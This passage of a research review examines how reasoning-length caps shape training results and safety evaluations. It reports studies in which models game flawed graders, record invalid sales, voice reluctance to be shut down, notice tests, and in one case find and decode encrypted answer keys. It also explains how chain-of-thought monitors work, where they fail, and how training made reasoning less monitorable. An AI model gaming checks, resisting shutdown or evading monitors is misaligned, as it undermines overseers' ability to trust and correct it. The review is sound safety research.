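GRPO can lengthen reasoning when the cap leaves enough room. A short wrong answer gets a negative advantage, which lowers the probability of everything in it, including the decision to stop. Some of the lost probability goes to continuing, often with another check. Setlur and colleagues confirmed this by removing the negative advantages from training on a number puzzle. The number of tries and the answer length stopped growing, and accuracy was lower.

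Setlur and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on easy mathematics problems with caps of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. The 4,000-token model did best of the three when tested at 4,000 tokens, but it gained nothing when the test limit rose from 8,000 to 32,000. The 8,000-token model kept improving up to higher test limits and beat the 16,000-token model even at 16,000 tokens, which Setlur and colleagues attribute to the noisier updates that come with long answers. A higher training cap is therefore not always better in a run of fixed length, although in the much larger ScaleRL experiments a 32,000-token cap eventually overtook one of 14,000. Training on harder problems with the 8,000-token cap gave worse results, because the model's useful attempts no longer fitted within the cap. The model trained only on easy problems did best on the difficult AIME 2025 set when allowed 32,000 tokens.

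Their remedy raises the difficulty and the cap together. At each stage they choose the smallest cap $B$ for which doubling the limit would improve the current model's score by no more than a set factor:

$$J(2B) \le \kappa\, J(B)$$

where $J(B)$ is the score on that stage's problems with $B$ tokens, and $\kappa$ is 1.2 in their example. They trained first on easy problems at 8,000 tokens and then on harder ones at 16,000. The result scored 43.8 percent on AIME 2025, compared with 35.5 before training, and continued to improve up to 32,000 tokens, twice its highest training cap.

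Applying the rule to AIME scores gives a rough idea of how tight the caps in the budget internalization study were. Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy rose fivefold between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, by 69 percent between 16,000 and 32,000, and by 19 percent between 32,000 and 64,000. The rule would have given a cap of 32,000 tokens, four to eight times what Zavidnyi and colleagues used. Ideally, the rule would be applied to scores on the training problems, but Qwen's typical answer to those was also long, at about 19,000 tokens.

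### Short windows without the penalty

Some researchers keep the short window and change what the model does inside it. *Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) breaks long reasoning into rounds. In each round, the model reasons for up to 16,000 tokens and then writes a summary of at most 2,048 tokens. The next round starts with only the problem and that summary. During training, the model receives a problem and a summary from an earlier round, reasons for another round, and earns a reward if it reaches the right answer. This lets it practise the late stages of long reasoning without generating the whole process each time.

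They applied this to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and tested it on problems from the November 2025 HMMT, a mathematics competition. Accuracy rose from about 40 percent with 16,000 tokens to nearly 70 percent with 512,000, 32 times the training window.

| Model and method | HMMT accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model, one answer of up to 16,000 tokens | 39.8% |
| Standard GRPO with a 32,000-token cap, one answer | 48.3% |
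| Starting model with rounds and summaries | 56.7% |
| Standard GRPO model with rounds and summaries | 60.2% |
| Model trained for rounds and summaries | 66.3% |

Most of the gain comes from working in rounds, which helps even a model with no special training. Training for the procedure adds another 9.6 points. On AIME 2025, this model scored 74.9 percent, below the 81.3 percent that Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a related model built for long reasoning, scored in a single answer.

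The procedure succeeds partly because its cap rarely cuts anything off. Nearly all of the starting model's reasoning ended within 16,000 tokens. When Wu and colleagues shortened the untrained model's rounds to 8,000 tokens, a fifth of them were incomplete and accuracy barely changed. At 4,000 tokens, nearly half were incomplete and accuracy fell substantially, because the rounds made too little progress for the summaries to pass on. This result is consistent with the finding that damage comes from caps well below a model's natural length. But the model worked in rounds linked by summaries, so we can't infer from it how the trained model would perform in one unbroken chain of 500,000 tokens.

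*Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives partial credit to attempts that run out of space. The model gets three problems in one prompt and answers them in order within 8,000 tokens. Each correct answer earns a third of the accuracy reward, even if the model hits the cap on a later problem. Suppose four attempts all hit the cap after solving zero, one, two and one problems. With one problem per prompt, four unfinished attempts would all score zero, and the model would learn nothing from them. Here their scores differ, so the update can favour the attempt that solved two. If the model can't finish even the first problem, the scores are all zero again and there is no training signal.

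For a 4-billion-parameter model, the method used 82.1 percent fewer tokens per training step than standard GRPO on single problems with a 32,000-token cap. For an 8-billion-parameter model, it used 79.1 percent fewer. On single problems from nine mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 75.3 to 77.7 percent for the smaller model and from 68.8 to 69.7 percent for the larger one, and answers became 22 to 24 percent shorter.

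The trained models did not keep their responses near the training cap. On AIME 2025, the smaller one averaged 17,498 tokens, more than twice the window that three problems had shared in training, and its score rose from 70.0 to 83.3 percent. One possible reason is that a prompt with three problems signals the model to be brief, and a prompt with one problem does not. Credit for early answers may also weaken the pressure to finish within the window.

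This is the best evidence that training in a short window need not harm long reasoning, but the accuracy results are less certain than the savings. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and the smaller model gained four while the larger model lost two. Yang and colleagues compared accuracy only with the models before training and used the 32,000-token GRPO runs only to measure the savings, so those runs may have produced more accurate models. The savings are per step, so the total saving depends on how many steps each method needs to reach the same accuracy, which the study did not measure.

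## Errors and misconduct as reasoning gets longer

A length cap can also distort what researchers learn about how models go wrong. Safety tests look for models that cheat, lie, object to being shut down or notice that someone is testing them. A short cap hides such behaviour if it tends to appear late in a chain of thought, and makes the model look worse than it is if further reasoning tends to correct it. Experiments have found examples of both, and of behaviour that hardly depends on length, but many of those experiments changed something else along with the length.

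### Separating length from difficulty

Some experiments ask a model the same questions at several length settings. Others don't set the length and instead sort the questions by how long the model reasoned about them. Sorting needs only one set of runs, but it confounds length with difficulty, because hard questions take longer and also produce more errors.

Error rates can rise with reasoning length even when longer reasoning prevents errors, because a model may reason longer on harder questions. Suppose a model spends 2,000 tokens on each easy question and gets 5 percent wrong, and spends 10,000 on each hard question and gets 40 percent wrong. Its error rate is eight times higher on the questions with longer reasoning. But suppose stopping the model at 5,000 tokens would raise its error rate on the hard questions to 60 percent. The longer reasoning then reduces errors on the hard questions,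 and the limit doesn't affect the easy ones because they take only 2,000 tokens.

Comparing a model's longer and shorter answers to the same question removes the effect of difficulty, but confusion can still make an answer both long and wrong. Stating a budget or changing the effort setting avoids that problem but changes the prompt. If accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer with both methods, the evidence that longer reasoning lowers accuracy is much stronger than if it falls with only one.

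### Questions that models get wrong by thinking longer

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema and colleagues used both methods on nine models, all released by mid-2025. To control reasoning length, they put a phrase such as "think harder" and a token budget in the prompt, or chose low, medium or high effort for OpenAI's models. The models reasoned for longer when asked to, but followed the budgets only loosely. For the other method, the researchers compared answers written with no budget in the prompt.

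The tasks were designed to provoke failures. In the simplest one, the model has to count the fruits in a prompt that mentions an apple and an orange, along with some irrelevant probabilities or Python code. The answer is always 2. In another task, the model predicts students' grades from their habits. A third consists of 200 logic puzzles, in which the model uses a list of clues to match people with positions and other properties. The table gives the results for three of the models.

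| Task | When asked to reason longer | As free answers get longer |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, with irrelevant mathematics | Claude Opus 4 falls from nearly 100% to 85–90%; o3 and DeepSeek R1 hold steady | Opus 4 falls by a similar amount; R1 falls from 70% to 30% with five distractions; o3 falls slightly |
| Counting, with irrelevant code | Opus 4 falls from nearly 100% to about 80%; o3 improves; R1 holds steady | Opus 4 falls, but less; R1 holds steady; o3 is mixed |
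| Predicting grades | Opus 4 and R1 make larger errors; o3 has no clear trend | Mostly no clear trend |
| Logic puzzles | Opus 4 rises, falls and recovers; R1 gets worse; o3 has no clear trend | All three get worse |

The counting results for Opus 4 are the best evidence here that longer reasoning can cause errors, because accuracy falls under both methods. The chains of thought suggest that the errors arise when the model starts on the irrelevant details, considers the simple answer, and then goes back to the details and tries to use them. R1's accuracy drops more, from 70 to 30 percent, but only when its reasoning length is unconstrained, so confusion could explain both the longer reasoning and the mistakes.

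The same doubt applies to the logic puzzles. With no set reasoning length, the model worked through the clues in order in its shortest answers, while in its longest it tried every arrangement and kept revisiting deductions it had already made. Gema and colleagues conclude that models overthink more when they choose their own reasoning length than when someone else sets it. But these chains may also have become long because the model had already gone wrong.

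OpenAI's models were less prone to distraction but tended to misjudge questions that resembled famous problems. One question gives the odds that two people in a room share a birthday, as in the birthday paradox, and then asks only how many rooms there are. When the researchers added more irrelevant material to such questions, o3's accuracy rose, apparently because the paradox became harder to recognise. This failure seems to depend more on what the model recognises than on how long it reasons.

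In the grades task, study hours were the best predictor of grades, with a correlation of 0.73. Without reasoning, Opus 4 relied mainly on study hours, but with larger reasoning budgets it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Including examples of other students and their grades in the prompt largely fixed this. The harm from extra reasoning therefore depends on the prompt, so a result from a prompt without examples may not carry over to one with them.

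On ordinary arithmetic tests such as GSM8K, the models kept their high accuracy as they reasoned for longer. The study therefore shows that a short budget can make a model look better than it is, but not that it usually does. (Accuracy can also go up and down between small budgets for reasons that have nothing to do with overthinking, such as instability between runs.)

Factual questions are a more common case in which extra reasoning may not help. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that more reasoning sometimes made models worse at them. A model can't work out a fact it never learned, but longer reasoning may lead it to guess. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, which summarizes Anthropic's report on that 2026 model, notes that higher effort often turned "I don't know" into a wrong answer. Ordinary accuracy scores hide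 this change because they give no credit for either response, so experimenters need to count wrong answers and refusals to answer separately at each effort setting.

### Statements of self-preservation

Gema and colleagues also used 15 sets of multiple-choice safety questions from an earlier collection. One set, Survival Instinct, includes a question about how the model feels about a decision to unplug it because a better assistant is available. The model can answer that it is okay or not okay with the decision.

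The share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60 to 47 percent as its reasoning budget grew. It tended to deny having any sense of self-preservation when it answered without reasoning. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, it often described a reluctance to lose the chance to help people, though it also questioned whether this preference was real or simulated.

No other model showed a consistent decline. Acceptance rose slightly for o3, from 72 to 76 percent, and also rose for o3-mini. DeepSeek R1 stayed at 71 to 72 percent. Most of the other 14 sets showed flat or noisy trends. The researchers chose Survival Instinct for closer study because its trends were clear, and picking the clearest of 15 sets makes a chance result more likely. A model's answers to some questions about accepting changes to its training became less cooperative when reasoning was switched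 on, then changed little as reasoning got longer. A short reasoning budget would be enough to detect that effect.

Sonnet 4's answers show that how a model describes itself can depend on how long it reasons, so an attitude survey at one length may not hold at another. They don't show that the model has a wish to survive or would act on one. The model faced no real shutdown and had no way to resist one. A behavioural test would have to give the model some means of preventing a shutdown and count how often it used them. The published trend also comes only from runs with stated budgets, and phrases such as "ultrathink" may themselves encourage introspection when the question is about feelings.

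The evidence on newer models is limited. Several of the same researchers revisited these safety questions in work published in 2026, but they tested Sonnet 4 again, along with o3-mini and o4-mini. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 in May 2025 and has since released several generations of Claude models.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

That later work, *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), instead examines whether a model fails the same way each time. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that competently pursue a goal their makers didn't intend. Such a system should make consistent errors. A system with erratic errors would be more likely to cause something like an industrial accident.

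To measure this, the researchers borrowed a standard way of dividing up errors in statistics:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much its individual answers scatter around that average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, between 0 and 100 percent.

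If a model answers a four-option question ten times and the correct option is A, we can write each answer as a list of four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. The error is the average squared distance between these lists and the correct list, (1, 0, 0, 0).

| Ten answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0% |
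| A four times, B six times | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.20 | 40% |
| A four times, B, C and D twice each | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.20 | 60% |
| A nine times, B once | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 90% |

With four A's and six B's, the average answer is 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, so the squared bias is $(1-0.4)^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.72$. Each wrong answer has a squared distance of 2, so six wrong answers in ten give an average error of 1.20. Subtracting the squared bias leaves a variance of 0.48. The model that spreads its mistakes over three options has the same accuracy but is more incoherent. To score a whole test, the researchers divide the total variance by the total error. Their main results use a related formula based on probabilities, and they report similar results with the squared version.

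Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models answered most questions at least 30 times. Among both science and safety questions, those with longer average reasoning showed more incoherence. On software problems, incoherence rose with the number of actions, or steps in the task, that an agent took. An agent can take many steps with little reasoning at each, so the software result is only weak evidence about the length of a chain of thought.

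Sorting questions this way also sorts them by difficulty, as Hägele and colleagues acknowledge. To remove that effect, they split the answers to each science question at the median length. The longer answers were still clearly more incoherent, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

This comparison is better, but it doesn't show that long reasoning makes a model erratic. On many questions, a model may be able to justify one or two options in a few sentences and the rest only with a long argument. Long chains would then reach more different answers than short ones, even if the model never lost track. Splitting each question's answers at the median can't rule this out.

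The researchers also varied the reasoning budget, which is the experiment closest to raising a cap. Larger budgets improved accuracy on the science questions and slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. So although a model's longer answers are less consistent, letting it reason for longer did not generally make its errors less consistent. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger budget gives a model more chances to backtrack and correct itself. Averaging several answers to the same question also reduced incoherence, and did so more predictably, because averaging reduces variance without changing bias.

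A silent cutoff could still make a model's errors look more consistent than they are. Shorter answers are the ones that finish before the cutoff, and in this study they were more consistent, so an experimenter who analyses only finished answers will probably find less incoherence than there is at full length. Counting every unfinished answer as the same failure makes this bias worse, because it records many different lines of reasoning as one outcome.

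### The dispute over incoherence

Soon after publication, RobertM criticized the paper in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. He objected mainly to its definition of incoherence and its claims about larger models. He did not dispute the results on reasoning length, and thought the paper could honestly have reported that incoherence rises with longer tasks.

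He objected that the definition ignores how much error there is. On this measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost perfectly incoherent even though it almost never goes wrong, while a broken model that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly coherent. He argued that the paper switches between this technical meaning of incoherence and the ordinary one, then draws conclusions about superintelligent systems that the experiments can't support. He also complained that the paper assumes models don't deliberately hide their aims.

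Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions were equally or slightly less consistent. RobertM thought the original presentation played down the finding on easy questions.

One of the paper's co-authors replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that the team had measured how consistent errors are across repeated samples. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein, another co-author, apologised for sloppy parts of the accompanying blog post but defended the paper. He said a model secretly pursuing its own goal would show up as bias, because it would keep producing the same unwanted outcome. He also called the link between task length and incoherence "extremely robust".

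His answer about hidden goals holds if the model misbehaves in most runs. But the last row of the table could also describe a model that takes the same harmful action in one run out of ten. The measure rates that model 90 percent incoherent, although its failures are identical and may all serve the same goal. A model that waits for a rare opportunity could produce this pattern. High incoherence is therefore weak evidence that a model's failures are accidental, at any reasoning length.

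Longer reasoning is linked to less consistent errors across several tasks and models, as Sohl-Dickstein argued. But the link comes from questions and answers that were naturally long, and the budget experiment mostly showed the opposite. It is a reason to expect less consistent errors on long, hard tasks, but not from raising a cap.

### Reward hacking at different effort settings

Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in a task or its marking. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) calls this specification gaming and tests for it in eight settings. In one, a file that should contain an article to summarise is empty, and the marking program gives credit for any summary in the right format. In another, the model is a sales assistant that can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. Two settings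 use programming problems with a test that expects a wrong answer, so only a program that games the test can pass every test.

The researchers ran six models with less and with more reasoning and averaged the rates of gaming over the eight settings.

| Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning | Change in gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | "Low" effort | "High" effort | Up; OpenAI's models had the largest increases |
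| GPT-5 | "Low" effort | "High" effort | Up; OpenAI's models had the largest increases |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2,480 tokens | 16,000 tokens | Up |
| Gemini 3 Pro | "Low" effort | "High" effort | Up |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2,480 tokens | 16,000 tokens | Up, but as high or higher with no reasoning |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2,480 tokens | 16,000 tokens | Up, but as high or higher with no reasoning |

All six models reward hacked more at higher effort, but the margins of error overlapped for three of them, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues describe the effect as weak. If effort made no difference and each model were equally likely to move either way, all six would move in the same direction about once in 32 times. The models were tested in the same eight settings, so their results aren't fully independent, and chance agreement is more likely than that figure suggests. Still, a safety test at low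 effort would probably understate these models' average rate of reward hacking somewhat.

For a single kind of task, more reasoning may either increase or reduce gaming. Every model gamed less with more reasoning in at least one setting. In the sales task, the two Claude models recorded fewer invalid sales with more reasoning, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded more. Switching reasoning off is also a poor substitute for a short budget, because the Claude models' gaming rate tended to fall between no reasoning and 2,480 tokens, then rose between 2,480 and 16,000.

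Some of the increase may reflect greater skill. To cheat, a model has to get far enough in the task to find and use the flaw, and the researchers saw weaker models fail to do so in the more complicated settings. A tight cap could therefore reduce reward hacking just by making the model less competent. An experimenter could check for this by counting how often the model gets far enough to choose whether to cheat.

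Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, tested whether reasoning affects signs of reward hacking in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it generates each token. They trained three small models on data that included examples of reward hacking, then used a classifier to look for these signs. When 5 or 10 percent of the training examples involved hacking, writing a chain of thought strengthened the signal in the Llama and Falcon models compared with answering directly. In Qwen, the signal changed only slightly or weakened.

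Over the course of the reasoning, the signal also started high and faded in Llama, but grew towards the end in Qwen. If that holds for longer chains, looking only at the opening would exaggerate the signal in Llama and miss much of it in Qwen. But these chains were 64 to 512 tokens long, and the study measured changes in an internal signal, not how often longer reasoning led a model to cheat.

### When more reasoning improves conduct

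Other experiments found that models behaved better with more reasoning. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) tested how instructions to pursue profit change models' decisions. In the main experiment, o4-mini shifted the most, by 20.7 percentage points towards unsafe decisions. In a smaller follow-up that varied the effort setting, o4-mini's shift was about 20 points at low and default effort but only 3 points at high effort. Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had resisted the instruction in the main experiment, also resisted it at every effort setting.

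The follow-up had only about 420 responses across five models and three effort settings, so the estimates are rough. If the o4-mini result holds up, a test at low or default effort would greatly overstate the effect of the profit instruction on a model that customers run at high effort. For the three resistant models, the effort setting would make no difference.

*Think Before You Lie* (2026) put models in realistic situations where they could deceive someone, and found that reasoning made them more honest. Part of the improvement appeared before the model had written any reasoning, apparently because reasoning mode itself changed its response, and further reasoning increased honesty again. An experiment with a short cap would capture only the early improvement, so it would overstate how often the model deceives people at full length. The study also found that reasoning that led to deception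 was shorter than reasoning that led to honesty. Because that comparison uses natural rather than imposed lengths, it is weaker evidence that adding tokens makes a model honest.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest that these opposite results depend on how much planning the misconduct takes. More reasoning may reduce misconduct that is a quick response to something in the prompt, because the model can reconsider, but increase misconduct that the model has to work out how to carry out. Lying in a conversation or giving in to an instruction to pursue profit takes little planning, while exploiting a flawed marking program often takes some. The explanation is plausible, but no study has yet tested it by varying both how much planning an exploit needs and how long the model can reason.

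### Do models notice tests more when they reason?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that notices a test may behave better than it would with real users, which would make the test's results misleading. If longer reasoning makes models more likely to notice, capped and full-length tests may also differ in how misleading their results are.

In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the "thinking" variants of Qwen3-80B, Qwen3-235B and Kimi-K2, which are trained to reason at length, with their "instruct" variants, which are trained to answer more directly. They gave each model 240 prompts, half in the style of an AI researcher and half in the style of an ordinary user. In the system prompt, they told the model that it was helping a real user in normal operation, and they asked whether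 it thought this was an evaluation.

The thinking variants identified an evaluation more often than the instruct variants in all three pairs. The gap was 9.3 percentage points for Qwen3-235B and 30.8 for Qwen3-80B, with Kimi-K2 in between. The thinking variants' reasoning cited clues such as an unusually structured request, which the instruct variants tended to dismiss as something a real user might write.

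Baek and colleagues take this as a sign that deeper reasoning makes models more likely to suspect a test. But the two variants have different weights, and the thinking variant's training may have made it more suspicious of test-like prompts even when it reasons very little. To isolate the effect of reasoning length, the researchers would have had to take one thinking model, stop its reasoning at several points and ask the question each time. The results therefore don't show whether a cap would make the same model less aware of a test.

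The reward-hacking study includes a similar comparison of four pairs of open models. In each pair, the version with more reasoning training gamed its tasks more often than the version it came from, by 32 to 170 percent. This effect is larger and clearer than that of reasoning effort, but the training changed the models' weights as well as how long they reasoned. Switching from a thinking model to an instruct model to save money is therefore a bigger change than capping the thinking model's reasoning.

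Baek and colleagues asked their models directly, but most developers look in the chain of thought for remarks about being tested, which are an unreliable guide to whether a model recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open models. A simple classifier using each model's activations could tell benchmark questions from real conversations better than chance. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's responses showed no sign of awareness in the text. The two measures were almost unrelated across prompts, with correlations below 0.19 in every model.

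Counting remarks also creates a problem of its own when reasoning length varies. Suppose every 1,000 tokens of reasoning have a 2 percent chance of containing a remark about being tested. The share of chains with at least one such remark after $k$ thousand tokens is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^k$$

This gives 2 percent for chains of 1,000 tokens and 33 percent for chains of 20,000, although the model is no more suspicious at any point in the longer chains. A cap would reduce the count simply by making the chains shorter. An experimenter can avoid this length effect by comparing the same number of tokens from each chain, or by asking the model directly at a fixed point.

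OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures "verbalized metagaming", in which a model's chain of thought discusses how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. The card also lists evaluation awareness as a limit on what its alignment tests can establish. Its main comparison is a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison doesn't show how either model's behaviour changes between low and high reasoning effort.

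Long agent runs give models more opportunities to recognise a test, but these come from searching and acting as well as from reasoning. Samsen Knowledge's *Claude Opus 4.6 can hypothesize evaluation contexts and locate encrypted answer keys* describes two such cases among 1,266 problems. The model suspected it was being tested, worked out which test it was, then found and decoded the encrypted answers. One of these runs used 40.5 million tokens. Groups of agents reached answers by unintended routes in 0.87 percent of cases, compared with 0.24 percent for single agents, apparently because they used more tokens and found more leaked material. A budget of 10 million tokens would have stopped the 40.5-million-token run early, but a cap on each chain of thought might not have prevented it, since the agent could have kept searching in shorter steps.

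## Monitoring short and long reasoning

Models that cheat, or that change an answer to please the user, sometimes say so in their chain of thought. Developers can therefore have a second model, called a monitor, read the reasoning and flag anything suspicious. OpenAI uses monitors on its reasoning models and internal agents. Short reasoning gives a monitor less to read, so a monitor that works well on full-length reasoning may miss misconduct under a cap. A test run under a cap may therefore make monitoring look weaker than it is on full-length reasoning.

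### What a monitor can and cannot tell

A monitor's prompt describes what to look for, such as tampering with a test. It also includes the first model's output, which researchers may limit to the chain of thought or to the actions and final answer. The monitor then gives a verdict.

Monitorability is how well a monitor's verdicts match what the model did, so it depends on the monitor as well as the reasoning it reads. As Guan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Monitoring Monitorability* (OpenAI, December 2025), reasoning written in French is useless to a monitor that can't read French, even if the reasoning accurately describes what the model did.

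Monitorability differs from faithfulness, which is the degree to which a chain of thought reflects what caused the answer. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The text leaves out a step the model used, so it isn't completely faithful, but a monitor that can fill in the step can still follow it. Monitorability is also easier to measure than faithfulness, because an experimenter can often establish what a model did but can't directly observe everything that led to it.

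### How OpenAI measures monitorability

*Monitoring Monitorability* uses 13 evaluations of three kinds. One kind is the intervention test, in which researchers change something in the prompt and check whether the model's answer changes. For example, they might add a patient's guess at the diagnosis to a medical case. If the guess changes the answer, the monitor should find signs of its influence in the model's reasoning.

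A process test uses problems that experts believe can be solved in only a few ways. One problem is to find the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, from the distance it travels before it decays. A model that answers correctly almost certainly used one of three known methods from special relativity, and the monitor has to find one of them in the text. In an outcome-property test, the result itself shows how the model behaved. For example, if a model's program passes every test for an impossible coding task, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should detect this.

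The researchers score monitors with a measure called g-mean²:

$$g\text{-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. Multiplying the two gives a score of 0.25 for random guessing and 0 for flagging everything. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because, if a model cheats in 1 percent of runs, a monitor that never flags anything is 99 percent accurate.

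Intervention tests need an adjustment, because the model may have given the same answer without the intervention. Suppose the researchers add a hint to a four-option question. Without the hint, the model guesses at random and picks the hinted option 25 percent of the time. With the hint, it follows the hint in 80 percent of runs and guesses in the rest, so it picks the hinted option 85 percent of the time. The experimenter sees only the 25 and the 85, and concludes that the hint caused at least this share of the hinted answers:

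$$R = \frac{0.85 - 0.25}{0.85} \approx 0.71$$

The adjusted true positive rate is the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags, divided by $R$ and capped at 1. A monitor that flags 60 percent of them has an adjusted rate of 0.85. The score is this rate multiplied by the geometric mean of two true negative rates, one for runs where the model saw the hint but chose a different answer and one for runs without a hint. If the monitor clears 81 percent of the runs with an unused hint and all of the runs without one, the geometric mean is $\sqrt{0.81 \times 1} = 0.9$ and the score is $0.85 \times 0.9 = 0.765$.

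This adjustment is lenient. In the example, the hint caused 80 of every 85 hinted answers, or 94 percent. A monitor needs to flag only 71 percent of hinted answers to get full marks on this part of the score, so it can miss a quarter of the answers the hint caused without penalty.

### Longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor

Guan and colleagues ran GPT-5 Thinking, o3, o3-mini and o4-mini at several effort settings on all the tests. They added three models on the tests that need no tools. These were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also at several settings, and two open models without effort settings, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek R1 model. The monitor was usually GPT-5 Thinking at high effort.

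Monitorability tended to rise with effort as the chains of thought grew longer. The researchers describe it as quite high at medium and high effort, and generally quite low when the monitor had only a short chain of thought or only the model's actions. A monitor that read only the reasoning did much better than one that read only the actions and answers. Measurements at low effort therefore probably understate how well a monitor would do with full-length reasoning. Overestimating monitorability is more dangerous, because a developer who tests monitoring at high effort and then runs the model at low effort to save money may catch much less than in testing.

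Longer reasoning improves monitorability more on some tasks than on others. One set of tasks gives the model broken tools or leaves out essential information, then checks whether it admits that it couldn't do the work. Some lies on these tasks left no trace in the reasoning. Claiming to have finished a task takes no planning, so the model can do it without writing anything down first. Monitorability was also very low in a test of whether models side with users who describe disputes they are involved in.

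### Does length itself make the difference?

The effort comparison uses the same model and tests throughout, so differences in difficulty can't explain the result. If difficulty did vary, it would probably hide the result, because harder questions lead to longer reasoning, and *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that monitorability fell as tasks got harder, for example as logic puzzles got larger.

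Two other results from OpenAI fit the length explanation. During the reinforcement learning of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, monitorability largely tracked the number of reasoning tokens. OpenAI also rewarded a model about the size of o4-mini for writing reasoning that didn't reveal what it would do next. Monitorability fell sharply, mostly because the model wrote far less. Length was not the only cause, though, because monitorability kept falling after the length had stabilised, as some chains of thought shrank to single filler words such as "Weasel".

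Reasoning length is a poor predictor of how easy different models are to monitor. At a given length, o3-mini's reasoning was the easiest to monitor and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was the hardest. The choice of monitors may partly explain this ranking, because they were all OpenAI models and may be better at interpreting the reasoning of related models.

Changing the effort setting can also change which questions count towards the score. The intervention tests use only questions where the prompt change appears to affect the answer, and a model may be easier to sway at one setting than another. The original analysis kept every question with a positive measured effect. If the true effect is zero, roughly half of the questions will still show a small positive effect by chance, and the monitor will be penalized for failing to detect an influence that doesn't exist.

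OpenAI later found that this had happened in one test, in which models could deliberately do badly to avoid being withheld from use. Late in training, the model had mostly stopped underperforming on purpose, so the score was measuring noise and monitorability only seemed to fall. In the 2026 release, Guan and colleagues fixed this by using 60 percent of the samples for each question to decide whether the effect is real and the rest to calculate the score. They also published results for GPT-5.4 Thinking by test and effort setting, leaving out points with too little data. The December 2025 comparison predates the fix, so its overall direction is more reliable than its small differences between effort settings.

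OpenAI's comparison stops at each model's highest effort setting, so extending the trend to chains many times longer is a guess. A longer chain can contain more evidence of what the model is doing, but also more harmless text that the monitor could misread, and g-mean² falls if false alarms grow faster than catches. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (2026) offers one reason for optimism. It found that models have little control over how they write their reasoning, and less when they reason for longer.

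### A small model that thinks for longer

A developer can often reach the same performance with a large model that reasons briefly or a smaller one that reasons at length. The large model does more computation per token, so it can work out more without writing it down. The smaller model has to write out more of its steps, which should make it easier to monitor.

OpenAI trained a series of models whose initial training compute differed by a factor of about 100, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares how easy these models were to monitor at equal average scores on GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025 and a set of programming contests. A smaller model at higher reasoning effort was generally easier to monitor than a larger one at low effort with about the same score.

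The smaller model usually takes more computation to run this way. For example, a model with a tenth of the large model's parameters needs about a tenth of the computation per token. If the large model solves a problem in 1,000 tokens and the small one needs 20,000, the small model uses twice the computation. The developer could instead have used that computation to let the large model reason for longer, which would probably have given slightly better answers. OpenAI calls the extra computation and the slight loss in performance the "monitorability tax".

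The size of the tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was a clear outlier. OpenAI also measured performance on the same kinds of task it used in training, and did not account for how long users would wait for an answer.

Asking a follow-up question may take less compute than having the model reason at length on every run, because a developer could ask it on only a few suspicious runs. OpenAI let models finish, then asked something like "Did you do something sketchy?" and showed the monitor the new reasoning as well. This improved monitorability, especially at low effort. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply to the question and not the reasoning behind it. OpenAI calls these results preliminary.

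### Training models to reason briefly

Training that rewards brevity may lead a model to omit anything it doesn't need to reach the answer, including an admission that a hint or a user's opinion influenced it.

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of training models to reason more briefly, using 2,223 competition mathematics problems.

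| Method | What the model earns a reward for | Which answers it pushes to be shorter |
|---|---|---|
| ThinkPrune | A correct answer within a fixed training cap | Only those that would exceed the cap |
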